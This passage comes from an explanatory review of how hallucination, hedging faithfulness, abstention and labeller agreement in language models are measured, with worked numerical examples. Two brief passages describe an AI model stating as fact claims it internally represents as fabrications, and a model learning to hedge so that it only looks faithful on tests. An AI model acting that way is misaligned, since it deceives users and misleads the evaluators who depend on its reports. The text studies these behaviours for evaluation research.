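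Other methods use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Liang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model's answer was correct. A probe that used features of the sampled answers scored an AUROC of 0.922 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects. Adding word probabilities and hidden states raised this to 0.965. For two other small models, the gain was at most 0.014. In the Qwen model, hidden states helped most with confident errors, which sampling tends to miss.

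This suggests that ten matching answers don't always mean the model is certain. It doesn't show that the model had detected its error internally, because the probes learned from answers that the researchers had already marked right or wrong. They may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

### The faithfulness score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, combine wording and confidence in one score. For a claim $A$ and $k$ further samples, they define the model's confidence as

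$$c(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of samples that contradict } A}{k}.$$

A judge model scores each claim's decisiveness, $d$, from its wording alone. If an answer contains $n$ claims, its faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|.$$

With the 6–3–1 split and the survey values for "probably" and "almost certain", possible answers to the library question score as follows.

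| Answer | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was probably Edward Lyle." | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| "It was almost certainly Edward Lyle." | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| "Edward Lyle designed it." | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Samuel Orme designed it." | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Walter Finch designed it." | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If Finch was the architect, the only correct answer gets the lowest score. That is reasonable, because the model would have named someone else nine times out of ten and the reader could not tell this from its wording. Needless hedging also lowers the score. "The library probably opened in 1907" scores 0.69 if the model gives that year every time.

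Averaging scores over all the claims in an answer can hide a low score on the most important one. "The library opened in 1907, Thomas Hale paid for it, and Edward Lyle designed it" scores about 0.87 because the model is sure of the first two claims. In a thin-evidence test, it is better to score the claim about the architect separately.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five then-current Gemini and GPT models on PopQA and on questions from Google users, drawing 20 extra samples for each question. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even when their samples disagreed. They left abstentions out of the scoring because abstentions contain no claim to score. A model that abstained on every hard question would therefore be scored only on the easy ones, so reports of the score need to include the share of abstentions.

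### Averaging over confidence levels

A plain average of faithfulness depends heavily on which questions are asked. A model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness equals its confidence. On easy questions where its confidence averages 0.95, it would score 0.95.

To prevent this, Yona and colleagues introduced conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort answers into ten bands by confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the ten results with equal weight. The model that never hedges now scores about 0.05 in the lowest band, 0.95 in the highest and 0.5 overall. Its wording is the same in every band, so readers can't use it to judge the model's confidence.

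A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the wording is informative, however. If a model always writes with the same decisiveness $d$, averaging over every confidence level gives

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}.$$

| Wording of every claim | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1 | 0.50 |
| "highly likely" | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| "probably" | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| "about even" | 0.51 | 0.75 |

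The last of these models scores 0.75, although none of them would help a reader decide which claim to check. The 2024 paper also gives 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness. That is correct if the level is picked at random from the two ends of the scale, but picking evenly from the whole scale would score about 0.67.

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues reported that leading models typically have cMFG scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and described the link between wording and confidence as weak. The scores alone can't establish even a weak link, since a model could reach 0.7 by adding "probably" to every answer. In the 2024 experiments, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA when told to hedge if unsure, but its decisiveness was still only weakly correlated with its confidence. Researchers should therefore report that correlation together with cMFG.

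### Faithfulness in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many reasoning steps before they answer. In June 2026, Gani and colleagues measured whether the wording of each step matched the model's confidence in that step. They tested seven models on mathematics, science, law, logic puzzles and expert questions, with up to 1,000 questions per dataset.

Repeating the whole answer doesn't work well here, because a second attempt may take a different route to the same conclusion. The researchers instead gave the model its own reasoning up to a given step, had it continue ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. They also estimated confidence from the probabilities of the model's next words and from its hidden states. The average scores for two of the models show how much the results depend on which confidence estimate is used.

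| Model | Word probabilities | Hidden states | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.759 | 0.734 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B looks more faithful than QwQ-32B on the first two measures and slightly less faithful on the third. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence across steps was 0.445 with word probabilities, 0.210 with hidden states and 0.163 with repeated sampling. "The model's own uncertainty" is evidently not one well-defined quantity, so a study that uses a single estimate can only show faithfulness to that estimate.

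These scores aren't comparable with the 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models, although they look better. Reasoning models' confidence often stays within a narrow range, which would leave many of the ten bands empty, so Gani and colleagues averaged only over the range each model used. Under this method, a model whose confidence ran from 0.6 to 0.9 would score about 0.75 just by sounding certain in every answer.

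The working also contained hesitation that didn't reflect doubt. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions given additional training on worked solutions in mathematics and science. On graduate-level questions, Llama-3.1-8B's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence, estimated from hidden states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The model had picked up the solutions' self-questioning style.

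If larger models behave the same way, a phrase like "Wait, maybe it was Edward Lyle" in a model's working is weak evidence that the model is uncertain about the name. But this comparison involved only two small models, and the scores cover the steps of the working, not the final answer. A user may see only the final answer, which could have quite different wording.

### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning for the model

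Decisiveness depends on how people read a phrase, but a model might use phrases consistently in a different way, such as writing "perhaps" whenever it is 80% confident and "probably" whenever it is 60% confident.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this possibility with a measure called marker internal confidence, which is the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain a given phrase. Confidence is estimated by repeated sampling. If "probably" appears in three sentences in which the model's confidence is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the value for "probably" is 0.7. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. It asked for at most one hedge per sentence and kept phrases that appeared at least ten times. It also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker.

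The values worked fairly well for new questions from the same dataset, differing from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the average error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" in one subject would be off by about a quarter of the scale in another.

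Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, partly because its markers all corresponded to similar levels of confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation across markers was only about 8% of the average. If "perhaps" and "almost certainly" both correspond to a confidence of about 0.9, the model's confidence is easy to predict, but its choice of phrase conveys almost nothing.

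The order of the markers looked more stable across datasets, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, but much of that came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it held up for the small Qwen3-1.7B. These lower correlations are closer to the 0.21 that Liu, Zong and colleagues found when they ranked phrases by accuracy.

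This gives some support to coding answers simply as hedged or unhedged. Finer distinctions in wording may reveal little more about a model's confidence, because many models don't use them consistently. Decisiveness scores are still useful for measuring how decisive an answer seems to readers.

### The case for counting only confident errors

Yona and colleagues argue for reserving "hallucination" for confident errors, and the mismatch between wording and confidence is central to their argument. They start from the difficulty of separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is 60% sure of every answer can avoid errors only by abstaining on everything. If only confident errors count as hallucinations, the model can give every answer with a suitable hedge. The reader then still gets the correct answers and knows to check them all.

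They also argue that this goal is more achievable than eliminating errors, which would require a model to identify which of its beliefs match the world. To hedge faithfully, a model only has to detect its own confidence, such as 0.6, and choose words that match it. Both the confidence and the words are inside the model.

One objection is that models may contain a signal that separates truth from error, which better probes could find. Yona and colleagues are sceptical because existing probes generalise poorly to new kinds of question. They estimate that abstaining would lose few correct answers only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they say no method had reached on questions that demand a lot of knowledge. The best probe that Liang and colleagues trained on PopQA has since reached 0.965. But that probe was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, and the same kind of probe reached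 only about 0.91 on trivia questions. The PopQA result strengthens the objection, but nobody has yet shown that such a probe would work on any question a user might ask.

A harder case for the proposal is a model that repeats the same falsehood every time. Suppose it names Samuel Orme in all ten answers and writes "Samuel Orme designed the building." Its confidence and decisiveness are both 1, so its faithfulness is perfect, but the answer names the wrong architect and gives the reader no reason to check.

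Yona and colleagues accept this. Under their definition, the answer is still a hallucination, but a faithful one. They reply that faithful wording is meant to express only the uncertainty a model has, and that developers have to remove mistakes like this one by improving the model's knowledge.

That is a good reply for Orme, because the model learned a false claim that a correction in its training data could fix. It works less well for a model that names Edward Lyle ten times because the name sounds right for an architect of 1907. Repeated sampling would make this look like an honest mistake too, although the model never learned anything about the building. Teaching it the right name would correct the answer for this library, but it would be just as likely to invent an architect for the next one unless it learned to recognise when it has no information.

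Yona and colleagues note that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant tends to concentrate its answers on one option, making it more overconfident than before. Ten matching answers may therefore partly reflect that training. One way to check is to ask who designed several made-up libraries. If the model answers "Lyle" for all of them, its consistency about this library isn't evidence of knowledge.

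Yona and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to hedge in a way that only looks faithful, by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of its own confidence. Such a model would do well on most tests, because models usually are less sure about obscure subjects. The matched library notes would reveal the problem, because the building is equally obscure in every version but the model should be sure of the architect only when the note includes his name.

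### When internal signals and wording disagree

Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is. Mason and Anand (2026) did this in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* with four small open models from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Their questions included common facts, true but implausible facts (such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings), things nobody could know, and plausible inventions such as a medical syndrome with a made-up name.

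The models reported moderate confidence when they answered factual questions correctly and the highest confidence when they made up plausible answers. Their self-reported confidence had AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36 for separating right answers from wrong ones, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the answers they were less sure of tended to be the correct ones.

Mason and Anand go too far in presenting this as a finding about language models in general. The four models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the main text doesn't say how many questions this test used. The result also depends on the mix of questions, and the inversion might shrink or disappear with fewer plausible inventions. A reply to "How confident are you?" also differs from a hedge in the original answer. Mazzaccara and colleagues found that a model could hedge fairly well in prose while its numerical ratings were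 badly overconfident.

In a separate experiment, Mason and Anand compared what models wrote with the probabilities they gave to possible next words. They used 200 questions, half of which had no answer, and measured entropy, which is how evenly each model spread its probability over those words. This entropy, calculated from a single answer and not grouped by meaning, had an AUC of 0.757. No text feature they measured, such as length, exceeded 0.70. The models' probabilities therefore contained some information about their reliability that was missing from their wording.

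The signal failed in two cases. Made-up citations had lower entropy than real ones, perhaps because a model can produce "Smith et al., 2024" more easily than it can recall a real reference. Plain abstentions also had low entropy, since a model can assign a very high probability to the words "I don't know." Word-level entropy measures a model's uncertainty about its next words, which can differ from its uncertainty about whether they are true. On five other models, including one with 671 billion parameters, the signal's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. These results don't show that larger models' self-reports are also inverted.

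Mason and Anand also offer a proof that nobody can reliably verify a model's honesty from its text alone. They first describe two worlds, one in which a Dr. Yamamoto published a study in 2021 and one in which no such person exists. A model given only the question must respond the same way in both, so it can't answer correctly more than half the time in the first world and abstain more than half the time in the second. This is correct, but it assumes that the model itself is the same in both worlds. A real model's training data would often differ, because a published study leaves traces. The rest of the proof concerns fabrications that take too much effort to check, which could well include an invented architect for an obscure library. The proof rules out guaranteed verification from text, but text can still provide useful evidence, since semantic entropy is calculated from text alone and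 detects many errors.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 gave confident answers while unsure "surprisingly often". This is the same mismatch that the faithfulness score measures, but in a much stronger model. However, "surprisingly often" isn't a rate, and cases that stand out to a developer may not be typical of ordinary use.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also reports that an early snapshot of the model, taken before training had finished, internally represented invented facts as fabrications. This suggests that a model can represent a claim as made up while stating it as fact, which is closer to Bortolotti's description of deceit than a simple gap in knowledge is. Later training could have changed the representation, the model's tendency to invent facts, or the connection between the two, so the finding may not hold for the version that people use. Researchers also have to interpret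 internal activity, and a pattern they read as fabrication might instead track something related, such as an unfamiliar name.

If the finding holds, a wrong answer that a model gives consistently may not be an honest mistake. The model could name Edward Lyle ten times out of ten and still represent him internally as an invention. Its confidence under repeated sampling would be 1, and its unhedged answer would count as perfectly faithful, but its internal state would suggest that it should have written "I don't know."

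## Turning labelled answers into rates

Once every answer has its labels, the three rates are simple fractions, and most mistakes with them involve the denominator. Let $T$ be the number of thin-evidence items and $S$ the number of well-supported ones. Then

$$\text{marked-uncertainty rate} = \frac{\text{thin items with a marker on the missing point}}{T},$$

$$\text{confident confabulation rate} = \frac{\text{thin items answered with a confabulation as a bare claim}}{T},$$

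$$\text{over-marking rate} = \frac{\text{supported items with a needless hedge or abstention}}{S}.$$

The first two rates have the same denominator, but they often add up to less than 100% because some answers may not count toward either. When asked who designed the library, a model may talk about the slate roof and never mention an architect. It may name Edward Lyle after a general warning that it can make mistakes, which fits neither rate neatly. Or it may name the right architect by luck, which some researchers don't count as confabulation.

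The two rates can also add up to more than 100%. If a model writes that the note doesn't name the architect but then calls Edward Lyle the town's leading architect, a researcher who labels each claim separately will count the item in both rates.

### Safety refusals

Refusals on safety grounds need a separate count because they don't show whether the model had an answer. A safety filter might block a question about a virus but not one about a library. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a news report on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, describes classifiers that screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. Either the software refused it or the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it.

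Suppose a filter blocks 30 of 200 thin items, and the model marks its uncertainty on 85 of the others and confidently makes up an answer to the remaining 85. If we count the blocked items as abstentions, the marked-uncertainty rate is 115/200, or 57.5%, and the confident confabulation rate is 42.5%. Over the 170 items the model answered, both rates are 50%, so counting the blocked items overstates how often the model marks its uncertainty.

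It is better to report the 30 refusals separately and calculate the rates over the other 170. The rates should also exclude answers from a substitute model, since they are evidence about a different model. Filters block some subjects far more than others, so a comparison between two models should use only the items that both answered.

### Two models on the same test

Suppose we give two models the same 200 thin items and 200 well-supported ones, and neither model refuses anything.

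| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Thin items with a marker | 140 | 160 |
| Thin items with a wrong bare claim | 50 | 36 |
| Thin items with a right bare claim | 10 | 4 |
| Supported items with a needless marker | 20 | 140 |
| **Marked-uncertainty rate** | 70% | 80% |
| **Confident confabulation rate** (wrong claims only) | 25% | 18% |
| **Over-marking rate** | 10% | 70% |

Model A's 140 markers consist of 100 abstentions and 40 hedged guesses.

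B looks better than A if only the thin items are counted, because it marks its uncertainty more often and makes fewer confident errors. But B also hedges or abstains on 70% of the questions it has good evidence for, so its markers are only 10 percentage points more common when evidence is thin, compared with 60 points for A. A model that put "probably" in a random 80% of its answers would match B's marked-uncertainty rate on the thin items, but its difference would be zero.

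We can also treat the marker as a crude confidence signal and calculate how well it separates thin items from supported ones. With two levels, marked and unmarked, the AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the two rates. That gives 0.80 for A and 0.55 for B, which is barely better than chance.

A reader who trusts only unmarked answers would also do worse with B. If all the unmarked answers to supported questions are correct, A gives 240 unmarked answers, of which 50 (21%) are wrong, and B gives 100, of which 36 (36%) are wrong. B makes fewer confident errors, but they are a larger share of its confident answers because it hedges so many of its correct ones.

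Most tests contain a far larger share of thin items than ordinary use does, which makes markers look more informative than they would be in practice. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 questions have thin evidence and that the models' rates stay the same. A marks 70 of the thin items and 90 of the others, so 44% of its markers point to a real gap in the evidence. B marks 80 thin items and 630 others, so only 11% of its markers do. That is barely above the 10% of all questions that have a gap, so users would soon learn to ignore B's warnings.

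### Counting lucky guesses

The confident confabulation rates in the table leave out bare claims that happened to be right. If confabulation means a claim without adequate support, these claims count too, and the rate rises from 25% to 30% for A and from 18% to 20% for B. The marked-uncertainty and confident confabulation rates then add up to 100% for each model, because every thin item has either a marker or an unsupported bare claim.

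Leaving out lucky guesses makes the rate depend on how easy the questions are to guess. A model that invents an architect's name will almost never get it right. But if each of A's 60 bare claims had been a choice between two options, about 30 would have been right by chance, and the rate for wrong claims would have fallen from 25% to 15% with no change in the model's behaviour. Including the lucky guesses gives 30% in both cases.

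The drawback of including them is that a right answer may not have been a guess. If A had learned those ten answers in training, the evidence wasn't thin for A on those items, and they should be excluded from the denominator too. A's confident confabulation rate is then 50/190, or 26%, and its marked-uncertainty rate is 140/190, or 74%. Reporting separate counts of wrong and right bare claims lets other researchers calculate the rates either way.

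### How AA-Omniscience counts answers

The most widely reported figures of this kind come from AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The questions require short, exact facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the prompt includes a statement that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The results therefore apply to models asked to abstain when unsure.

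A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers with each grade, and $N$ is their total, the three main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. It resembles a confident confabulation rate, but nobody establishes in advance which questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge and is left out of the denominator.

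There is also no equivalent of the over-marking rate, and needless abstention lowers the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong and abstains on nine. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it also abstained on 20 of the questions it would have got right, the rate would fall to 12/41, or 29%, even though it would still make 12 errors.

Hedged answers fit these four grades no better than they fit Anthropic's three. One worked example in the grading prompt asks who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model says it isn't aware of who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the answer counts as not attempted because the model says it doesn't know. The prompt has no rule for an answer like "It was probably Edward Lyle", which hedges without saying that the model doesn't know. If the name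 is wrong, the grader will most likely mark the answer incorrect.

Under a three-way grade, the grader's treatment of hedged guesses can nearly double the hallucination rate without any change in the answers. Suppose all 40 of Model A's hedged guesses are wrong. If the grader counts them as errors, A has 90 wrong answers among the 190 thin items it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of 47%. If the grader counts them as abstentions, the rate is 50/190, or 26%.

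Some answers counted as errors aren't invented. For example, the grading prompt marks "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is version "1.5.0", even though it describes the shorter answer as correct but incomplete.

### Current results

The original test had 6,000 questions, and the current version has 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

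On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model gave wrong answers to about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions. It did not answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

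Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have a hallucination rate of 4%. Carbon therefore answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has the top three net scores, at different effort settings, and the third is 64, so Carbon's net score can't be higher than that. With a hallucination rate of 4%, this means Carbon answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. It abstained or gave a partial answer on nearly all the rest.

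Fable 5.2 gives at least 12 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also at least 8 more wrong ones. Someone who checks every answer would probably prefer Fable 5.2, while someone who checks none might be safer with Carbon.

LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model can get a low rate even if it answers very few questions correctly, as long as it abstains on most of the others. A model that abstained on every question would score 0%.

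### Why the measures rank models differently

The first results, from November 2025, show the disagreement clearly. The models are old, but Jackson and colleagues published enough figures for us to calculate wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
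| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tie for accuracy, Opus has the best net score, and Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate. Haiku's net score is below zero because it gave so few right answers that even its modest number of wrong ones exceeded them. At the time, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36.

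The pattern has continued with stronger models. Claude Fable 5 came first on accuracy and net score but 15th on avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of its release.

A model's hallucination rate can rise while it makes fewer errors. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its successor gets 80 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on eight. The hallucination rate rises from 40% (20 of the 50 questions not answered correctly) to 60% (12 of 20), even though the successor gives fewer wrong answers. For someone asking this mix of questions, the successor is clearly better. The higher rate still matters for questions beyond the model's knowledge, because the successor is more likely to answer them than to abstain.

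Combining the measures doesn't settle the matter, because someone has to choose the weights. In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Fable 5.2 earns about 10 of these 15 points. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would earn the same with an accuracy of only about 53%, but its net score would be about 51, compared with 67 for Fable 5.2.

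### Accuracy and wrong answers rising together

Anthropic's system cards report the same trade-off between successive Claude models. On the public questions, Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5 a net score of 0.49, on a scale from −1 to 1. As mentioned earlier, accuracy increased by 11% and hallucinations by 6% over Opus 4.8. If these are percentage points, the net score rose by about 0.05 and abstentions fell by about 17 percentage points.

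The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a much larger increase on AA-Omniscience, with the hallucination rate up 14 points to 50%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic's breakdown divides wrong answers by all questions, whereas Artificial Analysis divides them by wrong answers plus abstentions. If a model goes from 50 right, 15 wrong and 35 abstentions to 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions, wrong answers rise by 5 points as a share of all questions, but the hallucination rate rises from 30% to 50%. Anthropic also used only the public questions, which could account for some of the difference.

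Anthropic reported a similar change in September for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly below that of Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error.

A net score can't show this kind of change. A score of 0.57 could mean that a model got 57% of the questions right and none wrong, or that it never abstained and got 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Because a wrong answer cancels out a right one, answering raises the expected score whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. That threshold is too low for a reader who needs a filing deadline or a drug dose. A developer who reports only the net score may miss an increase in confident errors, and both system cards rightly give the breakdown as well.

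### The cost of abstention

A developer could reduce the errors by making the model abstain more, but the model would then also withhold some correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

They generated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score. Scores for right answers came from Beta(1.8, 1.0), which leans towards high confidence, and scores for wrong answers came from Beta(1.0, 1.3), which leans towards low confidence. The two distributions overlap a good deal. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that poor calibration couldn't explain the losses, raised the confidence needed to give an answer, and counted the answers that remained.

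The table shows results per 100 questions. The first and last rows follow from the published figures, and the others are approximations calculated from the same two distributions.

| Wrong | Right | Abstentions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 72 | 8 | 52 |
| 15 | 65 | 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 53 | 37 | 43 |
| 5 | 36 | 59 | 31 |

The model loses only three right answers when the first five errors are removed, but it loses 17 when errors fall from ten to five. At the strictest setting, it abstains on more than half the questions and still gets five wrong. The net score peaks early, so a developer who tuned the model to maximise it would leave about 20 errors.

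The model could instead answer those 59 questions with a hedge. Of these guesses, 39 would be right and 20 wrong. There would still be five confident errors, and the share of marked answers would still be 59%, so neither figure would show that the reader had gained 39 right answers. This is a good reason to report hedges and abstentions separately as well as together.

The simulation uses one stylised pair of distributions and is mainly useful for explaining why a single pair of figures can't show whether a model has improved. Yona and colleagues warn that many claims of reduced hallucination describe a model that has only become more cautious, which would move it down a table like this one. They want researchers to plot the whole curve and show that a new method keeps more correct answers at the same error rate.

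The same caution applies to comparing Fable 5.2 with Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon makes far fewer errors, but we don't know how many right answers Fable 5.2 would lose if it abstained often enough to make as few errors as Carbon. If it still had more right answers, its confidence would be more useful than Carbon's, despite its much higher hallucination rate.

### Sampling error

All these rates come from a limited set of questions, and another set would give somewhat different results. For a rate $r$ measured on $n$ independent questions, the usual 95% interval is approximately

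$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

The right $n$ for a rate's interval is the number of items in the rate's denominator. For the hallucination rate, these are the questions the model didn't get right, so $n$ falls as accuracy rises. Fable 5.2 answered 3,000 questions, but its hallucination rate uses only the 630 or so it didn't get right. Its interval is therefore about 4 points either way, even before we allow for the rounded figures.

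Asking each question several times doesn't solve the problem, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. A model that confidently names Edward Lyle once will probably name him again. If we ask $n$ questions $m$ times each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question, the answers are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose we ask 200 thin questions ten times each and find a confident confabulation rate of 25%. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives an interval of about 2 points either way. With a correlation of 0.6, they are worth only about 310 independent answers, and the interval is nearly 5 points either way. If the model always repeats itself, they are worth 200, and the interval is 6 points.

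GDP.pdf tests how well models use long professional documents. Artificial Analysis runs each of its 100 tasks five times and reports the share of the 500 attempts that pass. At a pass rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4 points either way if the attempts were independent, but about 10 points if all five attempts at a task always had the same outcome.

Repeating a whole test has the same limitation. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1. They used this to justify running each model only once, which is reasonable. But all ten runs used the same questions, so that standard deviation doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the choice of questions adds a standard error of about 0.01, at least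 twice the variation between runs.

A simple way to get a suitable interval is to resample whole questions, which is called a cluster bootstrap. From the 200 questions, we draw 200 at random, allowing repeats, and keep all ten answers to each question drawn. We calculate the rate, repeat the process several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If several items come from the same source, as the versions of the library note do, we draw them together. To compare two models, we use the same draw for both and calculate the difference between their rates each time, since questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other.

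The bootstrap fails when a model never confabulates in the test, because every resample also contains zero confabulations. Zero in 200 independent questions is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. None of these intervals allow for mistakes in the labels, which need a separate correction.

With one answer per question, Models A and B have confident confabulation rates of 25% and 18% on thin items, a difference of 7 points. If we ignore that both models answered the same questions, the interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 15 points. Using the pairing might narrow the interval, but without it, B's lower rate could be due to chance. Their markers also differ in how informative they are, at 60 points against 10. The interval for that 50-point difference is about 39 to 61 points, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

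## How reliable human and automated labels are

The rates for Models A and B assume that every label is right. Two people can test this by labeling the same answers separately and comparing results. Suppose Ann and Ben each label the same 100 library answers as confident confabulations or not, and they agree on 90. Whether 90% is good depends on how often they would have agreed by chance.

### Agreement beyond chance

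Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table shows two sets of 100 answers with the same raw agreement.

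| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "confabulation" | 45 | 3 |
| Only Ann says so | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben says so | 5 | 5 |
| Neither says so | 45 | 87 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 85.3% |
| **Kappa** | 0.80 | 0.32 |

In the lopsided set, Ann and Ben each flag eight of the 100 answers. By chance, they would both flag an answer 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time and both pass it 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64% of the time, so they would agree 85.28% of the time. They agree on only three of the 13 answers that either of them flags. Ben could have passed all 100 answers without reading them and still agreed with Ann on 92%, but his kappa would be 0.

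In *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), two native speakers of Persian checked whether idioms written by language models were correct, incorrect or made up. They agreed on 94% of the idioms from Qwen3-235B (kappa 0.58) and 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1 (kappa 0.84). Kappa was lower for Qwen despite the higher raw agreement because Qwen made up so many idioms that the two speakers would often have agreed by chance.

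Kappa can also understate how reliable labellers are. Suppose two labellers each get 90% of confabulations and 90% of other answers right, and make their mistakes independently. If half the answers are confabulations, their kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are, it falls to 0.25, although the labellers are just as accurate. *PerHalluEval* (2025) therefore uses Gwet's AC1, an index designed for data in which one label dominates, and reports 0.89 for question answering and 0.91 for summaries. AC1 also depends on how common confabulations are. In the example above, it would rise from 0.64 to 0.76 as they became rarer. It is safest to publish the counts, so that other researchers can calculate any index from them.

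### How often people agree about hallucinations

Agreement varies with the task. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), three people looked for hallucinations in each text written by a Llama 2 model. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.55 for restaurant descriptions written from a list of attributes, 0.50 for replies in a conversation and 0.39 for news summaries. A labeller can check a restaurant description against one line of data but has to check a summary against a whole article. Hallucinations were also less common in the summaries, which may have lowered the kappa.

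Agreement is similar on other tasks. For real conversations between users and chatbots, *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) uses Krippendorff's alpha, a related index, and reports 0.60 for hallucinations and 0.73 for coverage errors.

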